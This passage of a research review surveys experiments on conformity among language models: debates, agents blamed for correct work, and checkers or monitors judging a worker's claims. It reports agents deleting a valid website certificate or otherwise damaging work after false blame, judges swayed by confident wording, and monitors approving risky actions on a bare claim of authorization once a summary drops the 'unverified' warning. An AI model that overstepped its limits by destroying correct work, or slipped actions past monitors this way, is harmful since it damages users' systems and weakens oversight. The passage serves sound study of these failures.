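Confidence could help them do so if it tracked accuracy, but it usually doesn't. In the first round of *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model. Correct copies reported only 1.6 to 4.6 points more confidence than wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models further, rewarding them for right answers and for high confidence only when they were right. They did this training in debates, so the models could also learn when to trust their peers' scores.

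With both changes, debate beat a simple vote on every benchmark for both models:

| Benchmark | Qwen, vote (%) | Qwen, improved debate (%) | Llama, vote (%) | Llama, improved debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 76.2 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
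| GPQA (hard science) | 33.5 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 85.4 |

The models had no training on the last two benchmarks, so the gains there suggest they learned something general. Training for correct answers without the confidence reward usually helped less, which is further evidence that the confidence scores were useful.

The comparison still favours debate in two ways. The improved debate chose its opening answers from ten samples, while the vote used five. The debaters had also received training that the voters had not, some of which directly rewarded correct answers. A vote among ten answers from the trained model would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the copies reading each other's answers.

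## One partner who insists

Asch found that a single opponent hardly changed anyone's answers. Language models can give way to one partner far more easily. This matters because developers often pair instances, with one doing a task and the other commenting on it. A lone partner has no majority behind it, so its influence must come from its arguments and how they reach the model.

### The same disagreement in two forms

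In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) presented models with the same disagreement in two ways. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to logic, and recorded each answer and its reasoning. They then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In the conversational form, the model received the other model's answer and full reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side form, it saw both answers in a single message and picked the more accurate one.

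The model's first answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the challenge was right in the other half. On average, models adopted the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time side by side. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up 80.3% of its correct answers in conversation and 43.4% side by side. GPT-4o mini was the only exception, giving up 26.8% in conversation and 35.7% side by side.

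The conversational message only asked the model to assess some reasoning and choose a final answer, without presenting the challenge as the user's own opinion. Putting the challenge in the conversation therefore seems to have been enough to make most models more compliant. But the challenger's argument was also the last one the model read before answering, which may explain some of the effect.

Kim and Khashabi then varied the wording. They removed some or all of the reasoning from the formal message, and they wrote short, casual remarks like those a user might type. The table gives averages for the eight models.

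| Form of the challenge | Correct answers given up (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Formal, half of the reasoning | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Casual, naming the first point of disagreement | 38.1 | 58.8 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 |

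Formal messages were more persuasive when they included more reasoning. But the bare remark "The answer should be C" persuaded models 84.5% of the time, while a formal message with only the answer persuaded them 24.1% of the time. Both give the model a single letter, so the 60-point difference comes from the wording.

Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual assertiveness. But unlike the casual remarks, the formal messages also included a request that the model consider its earlier analysis. A user who writes "should be" may also seem to know the correct answer.

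Argument quality still mattered. For 319 of the challenges with full reasoning, another model scored both arguments out of 25. On average, successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument, and failed challenges scored 2.6 points lower. The scores varied widely, so the higher-scoring argument often lost.

Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side form for correcting a model because it had the largest gap between the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of correct answers given up. Comparing those shares directly suits their sample, in which half of the contested answers were wrong. The balance is worse for a more accurate model, as with Qu and colleagues' panels. If the model is right on 60 of 100 contested questions, the side-by-side form would fix about 22 answers and spoil 19, while "The answer should be C" would fix about 37 and spoil 45.

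### Blamed for work that was right

Giving way can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning one that uses tools to carry out tasks, because it can delete files or take a website offline rather than just change a quiz answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when someone falsely blames their correct work for a later problem.

Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six domains. The tasks include securing a website, keeping a company's monthly totals correct and delivering files to a client. The agent either does the work and checks it, or takes over finished work along with records that support it. The agent then receives an accusation, for example from a teammate or in the project's instruction file, that doesn't specify a fix.

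The agent has good reasons to keep the work but can't disprove the accusation, because the deciding facts are on systems it can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Mao and colleagues measured three decisions:

- whether the agent accepts the blame;
- whether it still relies on the evidence for its work, which earns full credit only if the agent cites it before changing anything;
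- whether its actions damage the work.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the first two from the record of each run. Its scores matched human experts' scores in 85% and 88% of the runs the experts checked. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events and counted how many failed. In one task, they made 60 secure connections to a website, which all succeed if the agent keeps the approved certificate and all fail if the agent removes that certificate.

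They ran 14 recent models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Accepted blame at least partly (%) | Damaged the work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0 | 23.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.7 | 60.0 |

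Eleven of the 14 models damaged work more often than they accepted blame for it. In 59% of the runs in which Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 did damage, the agent had first cited the evidence that its work was right. Qwen3.5 9B nearly always accepted the blame before doing damage. A test based only on the agents' replies would therefore miss much of the damage done by the strongest models.

In the website task, an infrastructure lead blamed the certificate for a mismatch and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to sort it out. The agent acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it. Three other models kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour resembles public compliance without private acceptance, but the agent may have read the complaint as an instruction to change something.

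Mao and colleagues conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less well than work they inherit, but the evidence is mixed. Agents resisted on the basis of evidence 7 percentage points less often when the work was freshly their own, yet the average damage was about one point lower. Most of the ten stronger models did more damage to fresh work than to inherited work, while the four weaker ones did much less. The two kinds of work came from separate sets of tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these results.

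The surrounding software also affected how often models damaged work. Grok 4.5 did so in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a similar program. MiniMax M3 did so in 41.7% of runs in Claude Code and 30.0% in Hermes, a third program. A model's tendency to give way under blame is therefore not fixed, and one test can't measure it.

Simple safeguards prevented most of the damage. Mao and colleagues told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check in the workspace. This cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking destructive commands when the agent seemed to be giving in cut the share to 10.8%.

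Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, and the workspace never contains the facts that would settle it. A rule that demands evidence from the workspace therefore always favours the right response on the benchmark. In ordinary use, the same rule could stop an agent from fixing a real fault when the evidence is elsewhere.

### How much weight a partner's answer gets

A model may give way because it doubts its own answer or because it gives extra weight to anything a partner writes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) try to separate these two causes in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They model an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, with higher counts for answers it favours. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of answer probabilities are. The agent draws one set of probabilities from this distribution and uses it to pick an answer, so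 its average chance of giving an answer is that answer's count divided by the total.

After each round, the agent adds a weight to the count of its own last answer and another to the count of its peer's. With two options and a disagreement, the chance that it repeats its own answer is

*P*(own) = (*a* + *w*<sub>own</sub>) / (*a* + *b* + *w*<sub>own</sub> + *w*<sub>peer</sub>),

where *a* and *b* are the earlier counts for its own answer and its peer's.

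Suppose the counts are 3 and 1, so the agent starts with a 75% chance of giving its own answer. If both weights are 1, the counts become 4 and 2, and the chance falls to 67%. If the peer's answer counts triple, they become 4 and 4, and the chance falls to 50%. An agent with counts of 30 and 10 also starts at 75%, but with the tripled weight it falls only to about 70%, because the same additions change the ratio of larger counts less.

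Some movement towards a partner is therefore reasonable even without bias. The bias is the part of the movement that comes from weighting the two answers unequally. An ordinary debate prompt makes this possible by labelling one answer as the agent's "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. Choi and colleagues removed these labels and listed the two answers in random order as the opinions of two agents. If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has no basis for weighting them differently.

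This works best for copies of one model, since G. and Lindsey's results suggest that an agent might treat another model's text differently even without a label.

To measure the bias, Choi and colleagues took the rate at which agents adopted the peer's answer after a disagreement and subtracted the rate at which they repeated their own. They then compared the result with and without labels. In the table, a positive number means that labels moved the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative number means that labels moved it towards its own.

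| Model | Hard science (points) | Medicine (points) | Completing descriptions (points) | School mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.7 | −1.5 | 10.0 | −14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 | 40.8 | 53.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.2 | 58.4 | 31.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.6 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 7.9 |

Labels shifted models toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 cases. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time with labels and 51.2% without. Only Mistral-7B tended to keep its own answers. On school mathematics with labels, it repeated its own answer 53.5% of the time and adopted its peer's 23.3% of the time, compared with 45.9% and 30.2% without labels.

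The smaller biases are uncertain. Without labels, copies of one model should on average be as likely to adopt the peer's answer as to repeat their own, but the measured difference was as large as 15.7 points in two cases, including Mistral-7B on mathematics. A bias of 10 or 15 points could be partly due to chance, which weakens the evidence that Mistral-7B tends to repeat its own answers. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for biases of 40 or 50 points.

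Some agents may also have deferred because they were following the prompt rather than because they trusted their peer more. The labelled version listed the peer's answer under "other agents' opinions" and told the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" in an updated response. In the unlabelled version, the same instruction covered both answers.

This could help explain an apparent conflict with Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma 3 12B was much less likely to switch when it could see its own first answer. In their study, the model's partner gave only an answer, whereas the agents in the debates read full reasoning and an instruction to update.

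In most cases, hiding authorship reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of harmful revisions fell by 64.3% and the rate of beneficial ones by 14.9%. Even so, the debating teams' accuracy stayed about the same.

Removing the labels adds no new evidence about which answer is right, and Choi and colleagues' model predicts no general gain in accuracy from it. If copies draw their answers from the same beliefs, those answers reinforce each option, on average, in proportion to its existing support. For example, if two options have counts of 3 and 1 and two answers each add 1, the counts grow on average by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first option's expected share stays at 75%.

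Hiding agents' identities could hurt a team when one partner knows more than the others. Choi and colleagues gave one agent the role of a doctor and another that of a general assistant. Hiding these labels cut conformity to each agent by a third. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant on medical questions, so the experiment can't show what a team would lose by hiding the identity of a real expert.

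### Whether confidence persuades

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed a model one peer's answer and recorded how often the model changed its own. They define perceived confidence in the peer as the probability that the tested model gave to the peer's answer beforehand. The peer never stated how sure it was, so the experiment doesn't test whether a confident manner alone can persuade a model, as it can persuade people, although the title of the relevant section suggests that it can.

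The peer's answer depended on the probabilities the model had assigned to each option. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, 33% when the peer's answer was drawn at random according to those probabilities, and 29% when the peer gave the option the model considered least likely. When the peer agreed, the model changed its answer 3% of the time.

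Models changed their answers most when they had little confidence in their own and already found the peer's plausible. These two conditions tend to occur together because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In the Dirichlet model, a small increase in one count can change the answer of an agent whose two counts are nearly equal. The differences between subjects also fit this pattern. When the peer gave the model's second choice, the model changed its answer on 51% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but on only 9% of school science questions.

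Cho and colleagues also varied how they described the peer. A peer described as having a graduate degree changed the model's answer 51% of the time, and one with a high school diploma 46%. Expertise in the question's subject made more difference (55% compared with 48%). These labels resemble the authority labels that Qu and colleagues tested, and they are claims about the peer's ability rather than its certainty.

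Kim and Khashabi's casual remarks come closer to testing stated confidence. Models accepted "The answer should be C" about 31 points more often than "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." The blunt version raised harmful revisions by 33 points and beneficial ones by 28, so models complied more often but were no better at choosing when to comply. The two remarks differ in more than certainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

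In Hu's groups, showing members' confidence did not change how often the groups settled on a wrong answer. Both results may be right, because an average confidence score in a summary of many answers is easy to ignore, while a flat correction from the user calls for a reply. A direct test would have one partner give the same answer and reasons each time and vary only its stated confidence.

### Stronger and more stubborn partners

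A more capable partner can persuade through better arguments. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in debates on five contentious subjects, including the death penalty and basic income. Large and small models argued for or against a proposal, and after each of three turns a neutral instance of GPT-4o sided with the debater it found most persuasive.

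GPT-4o leaned towards one side on some subjects before any debate, so the fairest figures average each team's results when arguing for and against the proposal. One large model won 67% of turns against one small model and 62% against two. When all the debaters were large, two won 62% of turns against one. Being larger therefore outweighed being outnumbered two to one, though the study didn't test one large model against more than two small ones.

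This is weak evidence of deference, because GPT-4o's task was to pick the most persuasive debater and larger models probably argue better. The debate topics also have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether the stronger model would lead a partner toward a correct answer or away from one.

A partner's effect also depends on how willing the other side is to give way. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied this with eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that defends its own view to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement. They tested pairs of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on general-knowledge and common-sense questions.

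Without these prompts, pairs in which one debater started out right and the other wrong failed to agree on the right answer in 55% to 86% of cases, depending on the models and questions. These figures include debates that ended without agreement, so they overstate how often the correct debater gave in.

Yao and colleagues recommend pairing a more stubborn debater with a more agreeable one, because two very agreeable debaters usually did worst and the best pairs were often mixed. The evidence that very agreeable pairs do worst is stronger than the evidence that mixed pairs do best. On the common-sense questions, pairs of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% across the combinations of prompts. Pairs without any prompt scored 83.6%, and a single Qwen scored 85.5%.

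In debates between Qwen and Llama on the same questions, the best pair was two troublemakers, which scored 82.1%, about one point more than the pair without prompts. Yao and colleagues picked this pair from 81 combinations using the same questions on which they report its score, so the gain may be luck.

They also added a judge that read the debate and chose the final answer. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed its accuracy, probably because the judge had to choose one debater's answer and so couldn't agree with both when they disagreed.

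## A checker reading a worker's report

Developers often have one instance, the worker, do a task and report on it, and another, the checker, decide whether the work is correct. The experiments on conformity give a reason to distrust this arrangement:

1. A worker's report states an answer, so to the checker it is a peer's answer.
2. Models often move towards their peers' answers, including wrong ones.
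3. The checker reads the report before it judges the work.
4. The checker will therefore tend to approve whatever the worker claims, so its approval adds little to the worker's own word.

This argument applies results from one situation to another that differs in several ways. In an Asch-style experiment, the model answers a question itself, while a checker judges somebody else's answer, perhaps with instructions to look for mistakes. The checker also faces one source instead of a unanimous group, although a single insistent partner can overturn many of a model's correct answers. Models gave way less when they compared two answers side by side than when they were challenged in conversation, so a report may influence a checker less when presented as material to assess than as a message to reply to. A checker also sometimes has files, test results or a log of the worker's actions, while most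 models in the earlier experiments had only other participants' choices.

A checker that starts by reading the worker's report is more easily swayed than a model that has already answered, because most models hold on to an answer better when they can see that they gave it earlier.

How much an approval adds is something we can measure. If a checker approves correct work more often than wrong work, its approval raises the odds that the work is correct:

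odds after approval = odds before × (share of correct work approved / share of wrong work approved).

A checker that always accepts the worker's claim of success approves correct and wrong work at the same rate, so its approval is no evidence that the work is correct. If a checker instead approves 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, it is nine times as likely to approve correct work as wrong work. Work that had a 50% chance of being correct then has a 90% chance once this checker approves it.

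### The same answer with different evidence

If checkers just follow the worker, they should keep approving a confident false answer even when the evidence beside it changes. Jeffries (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Tools?* with a research assistant that searches a digitised archive for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The assistant has no direct access to the archive. It calls search tools, and code turns each result into text for it to read.

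The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could conclude that the archive holds only 20 such documents, and a checker comparing the agent's answer with the tool's output would see no conflict.

Jeffries prepared 40 cases, ten for each of four faults in the output:

- Scope: the tool searched only the first million characters of a text but reported a full search.
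- Completeness: the tool cut a list of results short without mentioning it.
- Uncertainty: the tool estimated a page number but presented it as exact.
- Provenance: the tool gave a document's number without saying that it wasn't the number of a scanned page. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item.

For each case, Jeffries wrote one false answer and showed it to three checkers from different companies. Each checker judged the answer twice, once beside the misleading output and once beside a corrected version that supplied the missing information.

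| Fault | False answers approved, misleading output | False answers approved, corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Provenance | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, all 90 verdicts reversed. The checkers saw the same confident answer both times and still rejected it once the evidence contradicted it. The transfer argument is therefore too strong.

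The experiment doesn't rule out that checkers defer when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the 1920 case, a careful checker could have objected that "Found 20 document(s)" doesn't quite establish the false answer's claim that the 20 results were all of them. The answer's confident wording may have made the checkers less careful, but Jeffries didn't vary how confident the wording was. The misleading output could also have misled the checkers by itself. When agents answered the questions from it, 62% to 100% of their answers contained a false or unsupported claim, depending on the fault. The corrected versions also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent from a document, so the added facts may not account for every reversal.

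The provenance exception probably arose because the correction was slight. It only changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]" in the output, and the checker still had to work out that a document number can't serve as a scan number. Agents answering these questions themselves did no better. Even with the new label, 94% of their answers gave a wrong identifier. Jeffries recommends that the software reject the wrong kind of number.

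### What the checker is asked

Jeffries also ran a control with 46 false answers that agents had actually written after reading misleading output about scope or completeness. Two checkers, neither from the company that made the agent, judged each answer. Jeffries varied the question and whether the checkers received verified facts that the agent had lacked.

| Question | Approved, tool output only | Approved, with the missing facts |
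|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Asking about correctness made no difference when the checkers lacked the facts. When they had the facts but were asked about support, they still approved 61% of the false answers, perhaps because a checker asked whether the output supports a claim can reasonably ignore everything else. They rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and were asked about correctness. But all 46 answers were false, so the control doesn't show how many true answers the same checkers would have rejected.

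Choosing a checker from another company offered little protection. Such checkers approved 92% to 95% of the false answers that agents themselves wrote about scope, completeness and uncertainty. Even models that share no weights or training can make correlated errors when they read the same faulty text. Jeffries chose cases in which the tools were known to fail, so these rates don't show how often checkers are wrong in ordinary use.

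### Confident wording

A worker's tone might sway a checker even when the evidence is complete. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on judges, which are models that pick the better of two pieces of work. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries of the same document. Most of the tests used two paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have won. The researchers then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts.

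The judges' verdicts shifted towards the assertive summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The confident tone affected their explanations more, and 48% to 67% of the explanations echoed it. A checker's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence that it ignored the worker's tone.

Giving the judges a rubric of accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that assertive text scores well on criteria such as fluency. In a method they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone. This reduced the shift to between 0 and 2 points, and only 18% to 26% of explanations still echoed the tone.

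Some of that improvement may come from ties. When the summaries had no labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference declared 82% to 94% of the comparisons a tie, while judges with neither method almost never did. Ties can't fully explain it, because judges using the rubric declared a tie in about 71% to 84% of comparisons and still shifted the most. But a checker that must approve or reject can't declare a tie, so Proof-Before-Preference may help it less. The study also gives no margins of error, so a shift of a few points could be noise.

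### Doubts that disappear in a summary

In a longer chain of instances, the checker may read only a summary of the worker's report. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the summary keeps a claim but drops the warning that nobody has verified it.

Hu wrote 40 requests for actions that are acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. A monitor (a checker that approves or refuses an action before it happens) read each request with one of four notes. One note didn't mention permission. Another read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". The other two stated that the action was authorized, one of them with the word "VERIFIED" in front. The table gives approval rates for five of the eleven monitors. For the open models, these are average probabilities of approval.

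| Monitor | No claim (%) | Unverified claim (%) | Bare claim (%) | Verified claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |

All five monitors treated a bare claim of permission almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-14B's jump from 8.9% to 97.5% approval overstates its trust in the claim, because most of the jump came from removing a warning that had made it cautious. It approved 75.1% of the same actions when nobody claimed permission. The claim itself more than doubled Llama's and DeepSeek's approval rates compared with no claim. Qwen2.5-3B comes closest to what the transfer argument predicts. It went from approving almost nothing to approving almost everything when the note asserted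 permission, even with the word "UNVERIFIED" attached.

Removing the marker also removed the planner's name, so a monitor could have taken the remaining sentence for an official record. In tests on two existing benchmarks, Hu kept the source and removed only the verification status. Average approval of harmful requests rose from 22.5% to 29.8% on one and from 62.9% to 73.5% on the other. These increases are much smaller, but the requests were also different.

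Ordinary summarising can remove the warning. Between 10% and 13% of summaries dropped it completely, as did 36% to 90% of notes that models compressed for storage in memory. When Hu passed the marked claims through a summariser and a memory step, the monitors' approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

Even before the two steps, the monitors did not distinguish well between safe and risky requests. The warning made them reject nearly all risky requests, but also 47% to 100% of a set of safe ones. After the two steps, they rejected none of the safe requests, so losing the warning had made them less cautious rather than worse at telling the two apart.

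A better summariser preserved the status in 98% of cases, but approval of risky actions stayed at 43% to 48%. Some summaries stated that the action was authorized and added only at the end that verification was not available. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two Qwen models but made a smaller one more vulnerable and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as a separate piece of data that the monitor would read directly, but didn't test this.

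### Checkers that reject correct work

A checker can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models read the task description and a program, then judged whether the program met the description without running it. They saw no report from the programmer.

The simplest prompt asked only for yes or no. The fullest also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the program. These are the results for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks:

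| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no (%) | Correct code rejected, full prompt (%) | Buggy code approved, yes or no (%) | Buggy code approved, full prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

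With GPT-4o, the full prompt prevented four approvals of buggy programs and caused 77 more rejections of correct ones. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model didn't reason its way to a rejection. It may have taken the request for explanations and fixes as a hint that the program had a fault, since the prompt asked for them only after a "no". Asking for an explanation without a fix raised GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct code to 58.5% but slightly lowered Gemini's and Mistral's.

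Nearly half of the 4,190 mistaken rejections across all the tests claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task description. Some of the others may be defensible where the description was vague.

GPT-4o's results under two prompts also show that a checker's approval and rejection can differ greatly in strength as evidence. When GPT-4o answered only yes or no, it approved 73.8% of correct programs and 2.4% of buggy ones. Its approval was therefore strong evidence that a program was correct, since it was about 30 times as likely to approve a correct program as a buggy one. With the full prompt, it rejected every buggy program but also 73.2% of the correct ones, so its rejection was very weak evidence of a bug.

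Jin and Chen didn't test whether a confident report from the programmer would have made the reviewers more lenient. But their results mean that a checker can be badly wrong even with no report to defer to, and that a low rate of false approvals isn't enough to make a checker good.

### What passes a checker in a shop

One experiment with customer-service agents provides data on both kinds of error. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) used simulated retail tasks in which an agent changes orders, arranges returns and handles payments. A hidden test determined whether the outcome was correct. When an agent finished, another instance of the same model read the end of the conversation and decided whether the task was complete. It saw at most eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and couldn't open the shop's database.

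This is close to the situation in the transfer argument, with a copy of the worker relying almost entirely on the conversation. Even so, the checker didn't just approve what it read:

| Outcome | Episodes | Rejected | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 137 | 83 | 54 |
| Correct | 92 | 16 | 76 |

The checker rejected 60.6% of the invalid episodes and 17.4% of the correct ones. Of the 130 episodes it approved, 54 (about 42%) were invalid, compared with 60% of all episodes before checking. Its approval therefore raised the odds that an episode was correct by a factor of about 2.1.

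In six of those 54 episodes, the agent never claimed to have finished, so the checker didn't review them. Excluding those six, about 39% of the work the checker passed was wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a false-pass rate of 21% because they divide the remaining 48 episodes by all 229, including those the checker rejected. The 39% figure is more relevant to someone who sees only approved work.

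Suppose that deference to the worker's account halved the checker's detection of invalid episodes, from 61% to 30%, while it still rejected 16 correct ones. About 95.5 invalid episodes would pass alongside the 76 correct ones, so the share of passed work that is wrong would be

95.5 / (95.5 + 76) ≈ 56%.

That is hardly better than the 60% without a checker, and the shop would still have to deal with about 57 rejections. We can't tell from the experiment whether deference had already lowered detection, because the checker always saw the agent's messages.

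If the worker were more accurate, right 90% of the time, and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the share of passed work that is wrong would fall from 10% to 5%. But 72% of the rejections would be mistaken, because there would be much more correct work to reject. The checker might also catch a smaller share of the mistakes, since a better worker's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

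The results varied by model and task. False passes fell by 6 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 100 for Claude Haiku compared with matched runs without a checker, though the Claude figure comes from only ten pairs. In a small test on airline bookings, the checkers again rejected 61% of invalid episodes, but they also rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones. Correct episodes were only about 1.5 times as likely to be approved as invalid ones, so an approval was weaker evidence that the episode was correct.

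Checking each retail episode cost less than one US cent. But the checker acted only after the worker had finished, and a rejection doesn't reverse a refund or restore a cancelled order.

### Judging before reading the report

One remedy is to have the checker reach a verdict before it sees the worker's report, so that it has its own answer to stick to. None of the experiments on checkers described here tests this directly. Proof-Before-Preference comes closest, but its judges had already read the assertive summary when they wrote their notes. It supports recording the evidence before reaching a verdict, rather than hiding the report.

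An early verdict could also do harm, because a reviewer that has wrongly rejected a correct program might keep that verdict after reading an explanation that would otherwise have corrected it. A fair test would include plenty of correct work and count how many mistaken rejections the reviewer reverses after reading the worker's report.

A less drastic option is to hide the worker's claims only while the checker decides what to look for. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues built such a checker for agents that carry out tasks on websites (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). The checker writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that wrote and applied them at once tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. It then compares the agent's actions and claims with screenshots, which take precedence when they conflict with a claim.

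This checker approved between 1% and 8% of the runs that humans had labeled as failures. An earlier checker, WebJudge, approved at least 22%, and another, WebVoyager, at least 45%. The design can't be the only reason for the difference, because the new checker ran on GPT-5.2 and the earlier ones ran on the older o4-mini and GPT-4o.

WebJudge doesn't receive the worker's final answer, but it approved more failed runs than the new checker, which does. Hiding the answer is therefore not enough to make a checker reliable, and hiding it may be unnecessary if the checker gives priority to other evidence.

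### Running the checks

A checker can also test the finished work instead of reading a report about it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this with hiding the worker's report at the start. One instance writes the acceptance criteria from the task and basic information about the initial files. It sees neither the report nor the finished work, so the worker can't narrow the goal to passing a few supplied tests. Other instances propose checks, run them on a copy of the finished work and review the results. A log of what the worker did can't satisfy a requirement about the state of the finished work, and a check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

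In a test, the system ranked recorded attempts at computer tasks, five per task. In 36 tasks, some attempts had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first in 30 of these. A method that scored only the written record of each attempt did so in 24 with the same model, and in about 28 with a different model and a different way of scoring.

The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage. A task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed, and the new system's few broad verdicts are more likely to tie than fine numerical scores. Sun and colleagues also didn't test the parts of their system separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from running checks, hiding the worker's account or using more computation.

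One example shows what running the checks can add. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, which together had to satisfy a stated equation. The worker's program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that lost precision when the entries differed enormously in size. The benchmark used only ordinary random matrices, and the program passed. The checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer didn't satisfy the equation. Running checks would also help with overly strict reviewers, since a claimed bug is easy to dismiss if nobody can produce an input that triggers it.

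Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the checker while it worked. With the checker, the agent solved 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems instead of 8. The work took about ten times as long, and they did not compare these results with those of an agent that spent the same extra time without a checker.

The six failures in the ranking test had three causes. In two tasks, the decisive checks couldn't run in the test environment. In another two, the checker rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it approved a failed attempt because its checks relied on the system state the worker had left behind. A check that treats the worker's output as correct can repeat the worker's mistake even if the checker never reads the report.
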